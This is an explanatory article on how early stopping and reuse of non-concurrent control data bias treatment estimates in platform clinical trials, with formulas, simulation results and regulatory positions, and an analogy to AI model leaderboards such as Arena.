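# Stopping One Arm of a Clinical Trial Early: The Bias It Causes in Later Comparisons, and Whether AI Models Added to a Shared Evaluation Pool Suffer From It

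## What do a trial that adds treatments over time and a pool that adds AI models have in common?

A platform trial is a clinical trial in which treatments enter and leave over time while sharing one control group. Researchers use this design because it needs fewer patients than testing each treatment in a separate trial. Sharing a control group also makes the treatments' results depend on each other. Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig (2025), in *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, showed that the option of stopping one treatment early can bias the estimate for a treatment that joined later, if that estimate uses control patients from before the later treatment joined. The bias can arise even when nothing about the patients or their care has changed.

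Operators of public AI model rankings similarly add new models and retire old ones over time, and they often rank a new model by comparing it with results that predate it. Whether these rankings have the same bias is an open question.

### Arms, control and chance

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new drug lowers blood pressure. They recruit 200 patients and draw lots to decide which 100 get the drug and which 100 get a placebo. Each group is called an arm of the trial, and the placebo group is the control arm. Assigning patients by lot is called randomisation. *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends randomisation because it removes systematic differences between the arms in anything that affects the outcome, including things nobody thought to measure.

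Suppose that after eight weeks, blood pressure has fallen by an average of 12 points in a trial's drug arm and 8 in its control arm, so the estimated effect is 4 points. A different 200 patients would have produced a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if the trial were repeated many times. If individual results have standard deviation σ, and the two arms hold n₁ and n₀ patients, the standard error of the difference is σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). With σ at 10 points and 100 patients in each arm, it is about 1.4 points.

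The estimate of 4 points is therefore 2.8 times its standard error. Statisticians call this ratio a z-statistic, and a common rule is to declare a drug effective when z exceeds 1.96. If a drug has no effect, z will still exceed 1.96 by chance in 2.5% of trials, a false positive known as a type I error.

### One control group, several treatments

Three separate trials of this size, for three drugs, would need 600 patients, 300 of them on placebo. A single trial with a shared control arm would need 400, with 100 on placebo. A platform trial can also add drugs after it has started. *The impact of heterogeneity on the analysis of platform trials* (Lee and Emsley, 2024) gives several examples, including STAMPEDE, for prostate cancer, and RECOVERY, for patients with confirmed or suspected Covid-19.

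Because the drugs share a control arm, if the control patients happen to do unusually badly, every drug in the trial looks better than it is. Partly for this reason, the FDA suggests making the control arm larger than each drug arm, for instance in the ratio √2 to 1 to 1 with two drugs and √3 to 1 to 1 to 1 with three. A patient's chance of being assigned to the control arm is then 41% with two drugs and 37% with three, still below the 50% of an ordinary two-arm trial.

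The smallest platform trial that raises the question of old control data has two treatments and two periods. A period is a stretch of the trial during which the set of arms stays the same. With 100 patients in each cell, the timeline looks like this:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 100 patients | 100 patients |
| Arm 1 | 100 patients | 100 patients, unless the trial has stopped this arm |
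| Arm 2 | not yet open | 100 patients |

For Arm 2, the 100 control patients of period 2 are concurrent controls, because they could have been randomly assigned to Arm 2 instead. The 100 control patients of period 1 are non-concurrent controls, because Arm 2 did not exist when they joined. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes both groups from external controls, who come from outside the trial, for example from an earlier study or medical records.

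Including the older control patients makes the estimate of Arm 2's effect more precise. Comparing Arm 2 with its 100 concurrent controls gives a standard error of 1.41 points. Using all 200 controls lowers it to 1.22, about as much as recruiting 33 more patients into each of the two arms would. The FDA nevertheless advises that the main comparison should generally use concurrent controls only, since patients or standard care may have changed between the periods (a time trend, or drift). It allows for exceptions, such as trials in rare diseases, where there may be too few patients to do without the older data.

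### Looking at the data early

Many trials include an interim analysis, a planned look at the data before the trial ends. Under FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline, researchers must write down the possible changes to the trial before it starts. At the interim analysis, they may stop an arm because it looks too weak to be worth continuing (futility stopping) or because it already looks clearly better than control (efficacy stopping).

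In the design that Krotka and colleagues study, the interim analysis of Arm 1 happens when Arm 2 joins, and the decision depends on the z-statistic for Arm 1 against control in period 1. The arm stops for futility if the statistic is below a lower bound, stops for efficacy if it is above an upper bound, and otherwise continues. With bounds of 0 and 2.58, Arm 1 stops if it is doing worse than control or if it leads by more than 2.58 standard errors. A treatment with no effect would stop in 50.5% of trials, 50% for futility and 0.5% for efficacy because it happened to do much better than control.

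Here, an estimate is biased if its errors do not average to zero over many imagined repetitions of the same trial. When a trial has an interim analysis, there are two ways to take that average. Marginal bias is the average error over all repetitions, whatever the interim outcome. Conditional bias is the average error over only the repetitions with one particular interim outcome, such as those in which Arm 1 continued.

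Conditional and marginal bias can differ a good deal. Suppose Arm 1 continues in half of all repetitions of the trial, and the estimate for Arm 2 is on average 0.4 points too high when Arm 1 continues and correct when it stops. The conditional bias given continuation is then 0.4 points, and the marginal bias is 0.2. If the estimate were instead 0.4 points too low on average when Arm 1 stops, the marginal bias would be zero, even though the estimate would be off on average in both cases. People who read the results of a finished trial know whether Arm 1 continued, so the conditional bias fits their situation better.

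### Pools of AI models

A shared evaluation pool is a benchmark or leaderboard where people add AI models over time and compare them through common tasks, opponents or baselines. The simpler kind is a benchmark with fixed tasks, where every model attempts the same problems and its score is the share it solves. To add a model, the operator runs it on the tasks and lists its score beside the stored scores of the others.

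Such a pool can change quickly. On 8 July 2026, according to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026), the team behind the benchmark Android Bench added Claude Fable 5, GLM 5.2 and several other models, and archived a few older models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The same day, it announced a move to a new testing framework. In a trial, this would be like adding some arms, dropping others and changing how outcomes are measured.

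The other kind has no answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a visitor types any question and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. The site opened in April 2023 and had collected about 240,000 votes on some 50 models by January 2024. It is now called Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) ranked 427 models based on 9.2 million votes, with Gemini 4 Carbon at the top and LLaMA 13B and Dolly 2.0, both from early 2023, near the bottom.

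Arena often adds models to this leaderboard. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, Mistral Large 4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 among the October additions to the text ranking. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a new model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking, and allows Arena to retire models from the voting.

With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, and plenty of them will have met rarely or never. Arena gets from votes to a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor i a single positive strength s_i and sets

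P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

The formula depends only on the ratio of two strengths, so doubling every strength doesn't change its predictions. Suppose model A wins 75 of its 100 contests with model B, and B wins 80 of its 120 contests with model C. The first result makes A three times as strong as B, and the second makes B twice as strong as C. If C's strength is set to 1, B's is 2 and A's is 6. The formula then predicts that A would beat C in 6 of 7 contests, or about 86%, even though A and C had no contests with each other.

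Early Arena data allow a quick check of this kind of inference. Chiang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its contests against an older version of GPT-4, which in turn won 59% of its contests against Claude 2.1. Combining these two results with the formula predicts that GPT-4 Turbo should beat Claude 2.1 about 75% of the time, and it won 76% of their 3,053 contests. One accurate prediction does not validate the formula in general. The formula gives each AI model a single strength, so it cannot represent a circle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Any prediction for a pair that has never met depends on the assumption that there is no such pattern.

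Published ratings are usually logarithms of these strengths, so the ratio of two models' strengths becomes a difference between their ratings. Arena's *FAQ* compares the system to chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026 means that the first-place model would win about 51% of direct contests with the second.

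Trial statisticians are also familiar with indirect comparison. Arm 2 and the control patients of period 1 were never randomised together, but Arm 1 and the control arm can run through both periods and so connect them. Krotka and colleagues mention an existing method that treats a whole platform trial as a network of direct, randomised comparisons and indirect, non-randomised ones. A leaderboard has much the same structure, with many more nodes.

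### The counterparts

| Platform trial | Shared evaluation pool |
|---|---|
| Control arm | Baseline model, or a human group |
| Arm that joins later | Newly added model |
| One patient's outcome | The result on one task, or one vote |
| Non-concurrent controls | Baseline results from before the new model joined |
| Interim analysis | A look at a model's scores while testing is still going on |
| Early stopping | Retirement or withdrawal of a model |

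Some of these pairs fit better than others. The baseline model is usually easy to identify on a fixed-task benchmark, but an arena has no single control arm. Each model's rating there depends on its opponents' ratings, which depend in turn on the ratings of their other opponents. Retirement is also a loose match. A trial stops an arm based on the trial's own results, under a rule its designers wrote in advance, whereas an operator may retire a model simply because its maker has switched it off. Krotka and colleagues write about medical treatments and do not discuss AI, so the likeness is a hypothesis to be tested, and the table alone does not show that their result applies to AI models.

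Unlike a clinical trial, a pool of AI models can often collect new data from an old control. A patient who took a placebo in period 1 cannot rejoin the trial in period 2, but if the baseline is a frozen model (a dated snapshot or a fixed set of open weights), the operator can run it again today, on the same tasks and with the same software as the new model, and replace the old control data. This works for as long as someone still has access to the baseline model. It helps much less in an arena, where the operator can bring back a model from 2023 but not the people who voted on it.

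## What goes wrong when old control data are reused after conditions have changed?

Researchers who analyse Arm 2 must either leave out the control patients from period 1 or compare Arm 2 with people who joined the trial before that arm began. If outcomes have shifted since then, including the earlier patients mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of the shift. This can happen even if every arm runs to its planned end, so it is a separate problem from the bias that interim analyses cause.

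### Why researchers want old controls, and why outcomes drift

Data from old control patients make an estimate more precise, or let a trial recruit fewer new controls. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, describe a hypothetical platform trial for non-alcoholic steatohepatitis, a liver disease. Measuring a patient's response requires two biopsies, one at the start and one at the end, so recruiting fewer controls means fewer people have to undergo them.

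Their other example, a trial in depression, shows how outcomes can drift. People with depression often improve a lot on placebo, and their expectations may affect how much. If a promising new drug joins the trial and the chance of getting placebo falls, patients, including those on placebo, may expect and report more improvement. The arrival of Arm 2 could then shift outcomes exactly at the boundary between the periods.

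Most causes of drift are more ordinary. The FDA notes that people who enter a trial at the start may have had the disease for longer than newly diagnosed patients who enter later, and so may have a worse prognosis. Standard care can improve, and staff can get better at running the trial. Some outcomes vary with the season, and assessors may change how they read biopsies.

### The error from simple pooling

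Let μ be the average outcome on control in period 1, d the shift between the periods and θ the true effect of Arm 2. In period 2, control patients average μ + d and Arm 2's patients average μ + d + θ. The simplest way to use the old controls is to pool them with the new ones. If old controls make up a share w of the pool, the pool's average is

wμ + (1 − w)(μ + d) = μ + (1 − w)d.

Subtracting this from Arm 2's average leaves θ + wd, so the estimate is off by wd. If outcomes improve over time, Arm 2 looks better than it is, because only its comparison group includes patients from the earlier, worse period. If outcomes get worse, Arm 2 looks worse than it is.

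When the periods are of equal size, w is 1/2, so a shift of 0.15 standard deviations produces a bias of 0.075. The table shows the results for a trial with 150 patients per arm in each period, where Arm 2 has no effect and the false positive rate should be 2.5%. The last column is the root mean squared error, √(bias² + standard error²), which measures how far the estimate typically lies from the truth. Shift, bias and error are all in standard deviations of the outcome.

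| Analysis | Shift d | Bias | False positives | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled controls | 0 | 0 | 2.5% | 0.100 |
| Pooled controls | 0.05 | 0.025 | 4.4% | 0.103 |
| Pooled controls | 0.10 | 0.050 | 7.2% | 0.112 |
| Pooled controls | 0.15 | 0.075 | 11.3% | 0.125 |
| Concurrent controls only | any | 0 | 2.5% | 0.115 |

At shifts of 0.05 and 0.10, pooling brings the estimate closer to the truth on average than leaving the old controls out, but it also produces more false positives. Researchers choosing which of several early-stage drugs to develop further might accept that tradeoff, while a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug probably would not.

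A larger trial makes false positives more common. Ten times as many patients would shrink the standard error but leave the bias at 0.075, so the false positive rate at a shift of 0.15 would rise to about 66%.

The "test-then-pool" approach, described in the 2023 review by Bofill Roig and colleagues, pools old and new control patients only if a test finds no difference between them. It offers little protection in a trial of this size, because a standard test at the 5% level would detect a shift of 0.15 standard deviations only about a quarter of the time.

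Lee and Wason (2020), in *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*, measured the damage from much smaller shifts. They simulated a trial with 550 patients on control and 550 on a first treatment, and added a second treatment after a quarter, half or three quarters of the control patients had enrolled. Outcomes rose by 2% to 8% of a standard deviation, either in one step when the second treatment was added or gradually over the whole trial. They ran each scenario 100,000 times.

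With pooled controls and a step of 8%, the largest bias was 0.060 and the median across scenarios was 0.040. These values equal w times d when old controls make up three quarters and half of the pool, respectively. With a gradual rise of 8%, the largest bias was half as large, at 0.030, because the average patient in period 2 enrols half a trial later than the average patient in period 1, so only half of the rise falls between them.

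A bias of 0.060 matters because trials of this size are designed to detect small effects. Lee and Wason chose 550 patients per arm to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. In their worst case, where the new arm has 1,100 patients, a simple z-test that should give 5% false positives would give about 31%.

One correction for drift assumes that outcomes change in a straight line over time. It worked when the drift was gradual, but left a bias of up to 0.038 when the drift came as a step of 8%. Researchers rarely know the shape of the drift in advance, so a correction that does not depend on it would be more useful.

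### Using Arm 1 to measure the drift

Arm 1 can supply such a correction, because it recruits patients in both periods. Suppose blood pressure falls by these average amounts, in points:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Arm 1 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Arm 2 | not yet open | 13.0 |

Arm 1's average rose by 1.5 points between the periods. If conditions changed by the same amount for the control group, the old control patients would have averaged 8.0 + 1.5 = 9.5 points had they joined in period 2. There are now two estimates of the control response in period 2, namely 9.7 from the concurrent controls and 9.5 from the adjusted old controls. The period-adjusted estimator combines them, giving the old controls a weight r:

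control response in period 2 = (1 − r) × concurrent control mean + r × [old control mean + Arm 1's change between periods].

With r = 1/4, this comes to 9.65 points, and Arm 2's estimated effect is 13.0 − 9.65 = 3.35 points. Concurrent controls alone would give 3.3 points, and simple pooling would give 4.15 points.

The weight depends on how precise each of the two estimates is. Write n₀₁ for the number of control patients in period 1, n₁₂ for the number of Arm 1 patients in period 2, and so on. The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. For the concurrent control mean it is σ²/n₀₂. The adjusted old control mean combines three averages, each with its own chance error, so its variance is σ²(1/n₀₁ + 1/n₁₁ + 1/n₁₂). Weighting the two estimates in inverse proportion to their variances gives

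r = (1/n₀₂) / (1/n₀₁ + 1/n₀₂ + 1/n₁₁ + 1/n₁₂).

In practice, researchers get the same answer by fitting a regression to all the patients, with one term for each treatment's effect and one for the change between periods.

With 150 patients per arm and period, the four terms are equal and r is 1/4. The 2022 paper by Bofill Roig and colleagues shows that the variance of the estimated control response falls by the proportion r, which is 25% here. The estimate for Arm 2 improves less, because Arm 2's own average is as uncertain as before. Its standard error falls from about 0.115 to 0.108 standard deviations, the same improvement as adding 21 patients to each of the two groups. If Arm 2's true effect is 0.32 standard deviations, a value Krotka and colleagues use in their simulations, the chance of detecting it rises from about 79% to 84%.

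Collecting more data in period 1 helps only up to a point. If Arm 1 and the control group are the same size within each period, r stays below 1/2 no matter how many patients are in period 1, because the drift estimate still depends on Arm 1's patients in period 2. If Arm 1 has no patients in period 2, r is zero, which is why the option to stop Arm 1 early matters for Arm 2's estimate.

Lee and Wason also tested this regression in their simulations. It was unbiased under both gradual and stepwise drift, but they judged that the old controls contributed very little to it, which fits the modest gain in the example.

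### When the correction fails

The estimator assumes that the drift is the same in all arms and additive on the scale of the model, meaning that it adds the same amount to every arm's average in the units the regression uses. The shape of the drift within each period doesn't matter for the estimate. For the significance test, Bofill Roig and colleagues recommend randomising in blocks, so that each small batch of consecutive patients has the planned mix of arms, or letting the variance differ between periods.

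If outcomes change by d₀ in the control group and by d₁ in Arm 1, the estimate for Arm 2 is biased by r(d₀ − d₁). Suppose control outcomes improve by 0.15 standard deviations while Arm 1's stay the same. If r is 1/4, the bias is 0.0375 standard deviations, half of what pooling would give, and the false positive rate rises from 2.5% to 5.3%.

The correction can also introduce bias where simple pooling would have none. In a vaccine trial, for example, a new variant of the virus might make Arm 1's vaccine less effective without changing outcomes in the control group. Simple pooling would be unbiased because the old and new controls are alike. The period-adjusted estimator would treat Arm 1's decline as a general worsening of conditions, adjust the old controls' results downward and make Arm 2 look better than it is.

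The 2022 simulations show the same pattern. Each simulated trial had 125 patients per period on control and in Arm 1, and 250 in Arm 2, and each scenario was run 100,000 times. When all arms drifted equally, the estimator was unbiased, kept the false positive rate at 2.5% and had more power than an analysis of concurrent controls alone. This held whether the drift was a step, a straight line or a rise followed by a fall. In another set of runs, control outcomes improved by 0.1 standard deviations. The false positive rate could exceed 5% when Arm 1 improved by less than that, and could fall below 1% when Arm 1 improved by more, which made the trial less likely to detect a real effect.

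The second assumption is easy to break with yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the response rate on control rises from 70% to 75%, and the rate in Arm 1, a harmful treatment, rises from 48% to 53%. Both rates have risen by five percentage points, but the usual model for such data, logistic regression, measures drift in odds. The odds of responding have risen by 29% on control and by 22% in Arm 1, so the drifts are unequal in the model. In this example the false positive rate is only slightly too high, at roughly 2.9% instead of 2.5%. In the simulations with a harmful Arm 1, larger differences in drift pushed it above 10%.

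The first assumption is difficult to check against the trial's own data. With 150 patients per arm in each period, the estimated difference between Arm 1's drift and the control group's drift has a standard error of 0.16 standard deviations. A standard test would detect a true difference of 0.15 standard deviations in about 15% of trials. Adding a regression term that lets Arm 1 drift at its own rate doesn't help, because nothing then links the old controls to period 2, and they drop out of the estimate for Arm 2. The gain in precision from using the old controls comes entirely from assuming that the drifts are equal.

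### Other ways to use old controls

One alternative to the regression is network meta-analysis, which treats a trial as a network of comparisons. The Bayesian Time Machine divides the trial into short, equal intervals and smooths the estimated drift across neighbouring ones. The meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior turns the old control results into a starting estimate of the current control response, and gives them less influence the more the earlier periods differ from one another. A newer proposal, *Robust and Data-Adaptive Integration of Nonconcurrent Data in Platform Trials* (2026), treats enrolment time as continuous, on the reasoning that patients who enrol close together tend to be alike.

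Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026) compared several of these methods in *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls*. They simulated trials with three, four and ten treatments and 250 patients per treatment, running each scenario 10,000 times. In the three-treatment trials with equal drift, pooling had the most power and the most false positives. The period-adjusted regression kept the false positive rate at 2.5% and had more power than using concurrent controls alone. The MAP prior produced slightly too many false positives.

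The Time Machine's results depended on how much drift the researchers allowed for between intervals. It performed much like the regression when they allowed for large changes, but allowing only for small ones increased its power and left false positives uncontrolled if the drift was strong. It also did worse when new arms joined at irregular times and outcomes jumped with each arrival, because the method relies on drift continuing at a similar pace.

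The regression gained most when successive treatments overlapped for an intermediate length of time, and gained nothing when each treatment joined only after the previous one had finished. When the earlier treatments drifted differently from the control group, both the regression and the Time Machine produced too many false positives, and the problem was worse when two earlier treatments deviated in the same way than when only one deviated. In the ten-treatment trial, each of the first nine treatments had its own random drift, centred on the control group's. These differences largely averaged out, and the regression's false positive rate did not rise.

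### Should researchers use old controls at all?

Old controls from the same trial are better than most historical data because the trial randomised them recently, under the same protocol and often at the same hospitals. In *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols* (2026), Kert Viele, a statistician at the trial-design firm Berry Consultants, argues that adjusting for time is usually safer than borrowing methods such as the MAP prior. Borrowing gains little unless the control group's outcomes stay at about the same level over time. Time adjustment allows outcomes to rise and fall, as long as the differences between arms stay constant. Viele points out that researchers commonly assume constant differences anyway when they report "the treatment effect" of a drug as a single number.

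If a drug's effect changes during an ordinary two-arm trial, the result is still a valid average of the effect over the patients who took part. But in the period-adjusted analysis, a change in Arm 1's effect distorts the estimate for a different drug.

Lee and Wason advise against using old controls when a trial must strictly limit false positives, and recommend sizing late-stage trials as if only concurrent controls will count. In their simulations, pooling was safe only if the drift was below about 0.5% of a standard deviation. They accept that old controls can make estimates more accurate when drift is small. In their 2022 paper, Bofill Roig and colleagues are more favourable to using old controls, especially in small trials, where the gain in precision can outweigh a possible bias. They recommend the period-adjusted regression for most trials that use old controls, along with a second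 analysis that uses only concurrent controls.

Both sides found that pooling fails under drift and that the regression works when the drift is equal and additive. They differ mainly over whether a small gain in precision justifies an assumption that the trial can barely test. For a trial meant to support a drug's approval, the cautious view seems stronger, since the gain in the example above was equivalent to adding only 21 patients per group. The gain matters more in a rare disease, where it may be impossible to find that many more patients.

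Regulators have mostly been cautious about reusing old control data but allow exceptions. In a 2023 review, Bofill Roig and colleagues examined 37 European and US guidelines. Only four dealt with platform trials, and most were about historical or external controls. Thirty raised the concern that old and new patients may not be comparable, and 12 accepted such controls for rare diseases.

In December 2023, the FDA announced the original draft of *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development*, its guidance on the shared plans under which platform trials run. That draft favoured concurrent controls, and the June 2026 revision keeps them as the default. Cytel's *The FDA Revises Master Protocol Guidance* (2026) describes the overall direction as unchanged. Under the revision, control patients should be "concurrently eligible", meaning they could actually have been assigned to the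 drug in question. This also excludes, for example, a control patient whose kidney disease would have barred them from taking it.

The FDA now says that researchers may be able to justify using non-concurrent control data in "rare circumstances". They must agree on this with the agency before the trial starts, so that nobody can propose adding old controls after seeing, say, that the current control group has done badly. The agency also wants a method that accounts for drift, such as time adjustment, Bayesian borrowing or network meta-analysis, and further analyses showing how much the old data affect the result. It warns that bias can remain even after these corrections. It also notes that sharing a control group greatly reduces the number of patients needed, even if each drug is compared only with concurrent controls.

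The European position is less settled. The European Medicines Agency planned a paper on platform trials that would cover non-concurrent controls. A draft was due in March 2024, but the agency warned that it might take longer.

*Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* (2026) points out that drift biases even a comparison with concurrent controls if the trial changes the proportions in which it assigns patients. Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to a drug and 100 to control, then 50 to the drug and 100 to control after a third arm opens, and outcomes improve by 0.15 standard deviations between the two periods. A third of the drug patients and half of the control patients come from the later period, so a simple comparison understates the drug's effect by 0.025 standard deviations. Comparing the drug with control within each period and then averaging the two results avoids this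 error.

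## How does early stopping bias the estimate for the arm that is stopped?

Even if outcomes do not drift, an interim analysis can bias the estimate for the arm it examines, because luck is usually part of why an arm stops. The estimated effect tends to be too high for an arm that stops for efficacy, which has probably been lucky, and too low for an arm that stops for futility, which has probably been unlucky.

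### A drug with no effect

Suppose a drug has no effect on an outcome with a standard deviation of 1. Researchers give it to 150 patients, give a placebo to another 150 and compare the averages. If the drug group's average is worse, they stop. Otherwise they recruit another 150 patients per group and base the final estimate on all 600.

The interim difference has a standard error of √(2/150) = 0.115 and is equally likely to be above or below zero, so half of these trials stop. When a normally distributed estimate falls below its mean, it is on average 0.80 standard errors below it. The interim difference therefore averages −0.092 in the trials that stop and +0.092 in the trials that continue.

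In a stopped trial, −0.092 is also the average final estimate, because no more data arrive. In a continuing trial, the new patients know nothing of the earlier luck, and the difference between their groups averages zero. The final estimate gives the two stages equal weight, so it averages (0.092 + 0)/2 = +0.046. Over all trials, the average is

½ × (−0.092) + ½ × (+0.046) = −0.023.

Across all trials, the estimate is too low on average (a negative marginal bias), but among trials that continue to the second stage, it is too high on average (a positive conditional bias). The marginal bias is negative because second-stage data halve the average overestimate in trials that continue, while trials that stop collect no more data to reduce their underestimate.

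Among trials that continue, 4.9% produce a false positive at the usual threshold of 1.96 for the final z-statistic, about twice the intended rate. Across all trials, the rate is still just under 2.5%, because stopped trials never produce a positive result.

In a stopped trial, patients in the drug group average 0.046 below their true mean and control patients average 0.046 above theirs, so each group accounts for half of the bad luck. An interim decision can affect the estimate for a later arm through the shared controls.

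For a drug with true effect θ, let s be the standard error of the interim difference and δ = θ/s. With φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the area to its left, the three biases are

- if stopped: −s × φ(δ)/Φ(−δ)
- if continued: +(s/2) × φ(δ)/Φ(δ)
- overall: −(s/2) × φ(δ).

| True effect | Chance of stopping | Bias if stopped | Bias if continued | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
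| 0 | 50% | −0.092 | +0.046 | −0.023 |
| 0.10 | 19% | −0.164 | +0.020 | −0.016 |
| 0.32 | 0.3% | −0.355 | +0.0005 | −0.0005 |

An arm with a better drug is stopped less often, but its estimate is further off when it is stopped. Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, summarise the same pattern from their earlier theoretical work. They consider the overall bias a minor concern because few trials stop early, and worry more about the large underestimates in those that do.

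### Stopping because a drug looks good

Stopping for efficacy reverses the signs of the biases. If the researchers in the example stop only when the drug leads by more than 2.58 standard errors, they rarely stop a drug that has no effect, but when they do, its estimated effect averages 0.33.

When a trial can stop for either futility or efficacy, the conditional biases can cancel out. Suppose the true effect is 0.15, and the trial stops if the drug is behind or if it passes the same upper bound. About 10% of trials stop for futility, with an average estimate of −0.05, and another 10% stop for efficacy, with an average estimate of 0.35. These averages are 0.20 below and 0.20 above the true effect, and the estimate is unbiased in the trials that continue, so the marginal bias is zero.

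*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations based on the design of MUSEC, a real trial that tested a cannabis extract against muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis. The trial could stop early only for efficacy. When the extract truly helped an extra 14% of patients, 37% of the simulated trials stopped early. The estimated benefit averaged 19.7 percentage points in the trials that stopped early, 11.3 in the ones that continued and 14.4 overall.

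Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of about 500 patients to estimate how far off the published result of a trial stopped for benefit is likely to be. They used a panel's judgement of how often new drugs work and how well. In the 5% of trials that stopped early, the drug appeared to cut the risk of a bad outcome by a median of 55%, but the true median reduction was 39%.

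Early stopping caused only part of the overestimate. When the researchers ran similar trials to completion and kept those with a significant benefit, the results were still too high by a median of 5 percentage points, compared with 15 in the trials that stopped early, because selecting only positive results tends to pick out lucky ones. The size of the error depended mainly on how many bad outcomes, such as blood clots, had occurred by the time of the analysis, with a median of 72 in the stopped trials and 194 in the completed ones. Simulated trials of more than 9,000 patients that stopped early were off by only about 2 points.

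This helps explain why some statisticians are less worried. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Freidlin and Korn, who compared trials stopped for efficacy with suitable positive trials of fixed size. The stopped trials usually overestimated the effect by only a little more than the fixed-size trials did. Freidlin and Korn concluded that stopping a well-designed trial after at least half of the planned data has a negligible impact on the estimate.

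### The direction of the bias in general

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) works out the direction of these errors for a much wider class of experiments, called multi-armed bandits. In these experiments, the experimenter draws results one at a time from several arms, and the results so far may influence which arm to draw from next, when to end the experiment and which arm to report. The theorems assume that every arm has at least one result and that each arm's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which rules out drift. The distribution needs a finite mean but can otherwise have almost any shape.

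Sampling that favours arms that look good biases their averages downward. An arm that starts badly gets few further draws, so its average stays low, while an arm that starts well gets many, which bring its average back down towards the true value. This holds when a higher result from an arm, with everything else unchanged, never reduces the number of draws that arm has received by any given time, and when neither the end of the experiment nor the choice of arm to report depends on the results. Futility stopping has the same effect, because an arm gets a second stage only if the first went well.

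Ending the experiment when an arm looks good pushes that arm's average up. This holds when a higher result can only make the experiment end sooner, and neither the order of the draws nor the choice of arm depends on the results. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin until the first head and then reports the share of heads will report 100% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and so on. These reports average 69%, although the true chance of heads is 50%.

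Reporting the arm that looks best also pushes the reported average up. This holds if a higher result never makes an arm less likely to be reported, and if neither the sampling nor when the experiment ends depends on the results. If researchers test ten useless drugs in separate trials with 150 patients per group, the highest of the ten estimated effects will average 0.18.

When an experiment combines these features, the bias can go either way. It is still provably upward for the arm reported by lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best arm that bases all three decisions on the results.

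They also derived a formula for the bias of an arm's average when the arm to be reported is fixed in advance:

bias = −Cov(average, number of draws) / expected number of draws.

The covariance is positive when larger samples tend to have higher averages. In the drug example, each difference between a drug patient and a control patient counts as one draw. The trial has 150 draws if it stops and 300 if it continues, or 225 on average. The covariance is 5.18, so the formula gives −5.18/225 = −0.023, as before.

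The bias after a particular outcome can differ from the bias averaged over all possible outcomes. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the example of a company that tests several prototypes of an online service. It stops testing a prototype and calls it promising as soon as its average revenue crosses an upper boundary, and drops it if this has not happened by a deadline. The average of a dropped prototype tends to be too low, even though each prototype's average is too high over all possible outcomes. A company that considered only the overall bias might wrongly infer that the dropped prototypes are even worse than they look.

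The same paper covers sequential halving, in which an experimenter repeatedly drops the weaker half of the arms until one is left. An arm's average is too low when the arm loses and too high when it wins, and it is too low across all outcomes combined. In a test of two arms that can stop at an upper or a lower boundary, the estimated difference between them is exaggerated towards whichever boundary it crosses, which the paper calls "the direction of decision".

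All of this concerns the sign of the bias, but its size can still be small. Quadrupling the number of patients would halve every bias in the first row of the table.

### Which bias matters?

Robertson and colleagues report that statisticians have reached no consensus on whether to judge an estimate by its marginal or its conditional bias. The case for conditional bias is that readers know whether the trial stopped early. Robertson and colleagues quote a 1999 paper by Troendle and Yu, who considered estimators that are too high after early stopping, too low otherwise and right on average. Troendle and Yu doubted that being right on average would comfort a scientist who knows that the trial stopped at its first interim analysis. Robertson and colleagues see value in both views but slightly prefer conditional estimators.

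Asikanius and colleagues, who include statisticians from drug regulators and companies, are more sceptical of conditional corrections. They note that these corrections reduce the bias without removing it and make the estimate more variable. A corrected estimate can even suggest no benefit from a drug whose trial stopped because the drug seemed to work. They would hesitate to put a conditionally corrected estimate in a drug's official product information, and they call for more debate.

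The choice between correcting for marginal bias and correcting for conditional bias can change the reported result considerably. In a fictional cancer trial that stops early for efficacy, the usual estimate is that the drug reduces the rate of progression or death by 39%. Correcting for marginal bias lowers the estimate to 38%, while correcting for conditional bias lowers it to 22%.

In MUSEC, the two kinds of correction can move the estimate in opposite directions. The extract came close to the boundary for efficacy at the interim analysis, but the trial continued, and the final estimate was a benefit of 13.7 percentage points. Three corrections for marginal bias lower it to between 12.8 and 13.4 points, because trials that can stop for efficacy overestimate the benefit on average. Two corrections for conditional bias raise it to 17.2 and 19.1 points, because chance has probably favoured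 the treatment less in a trial that continues than in one that stops. A third conditional method uses only the 79 patients analysed after the interim analysis and gives 11.4 points, with about twice the standard error of the usual estimate.

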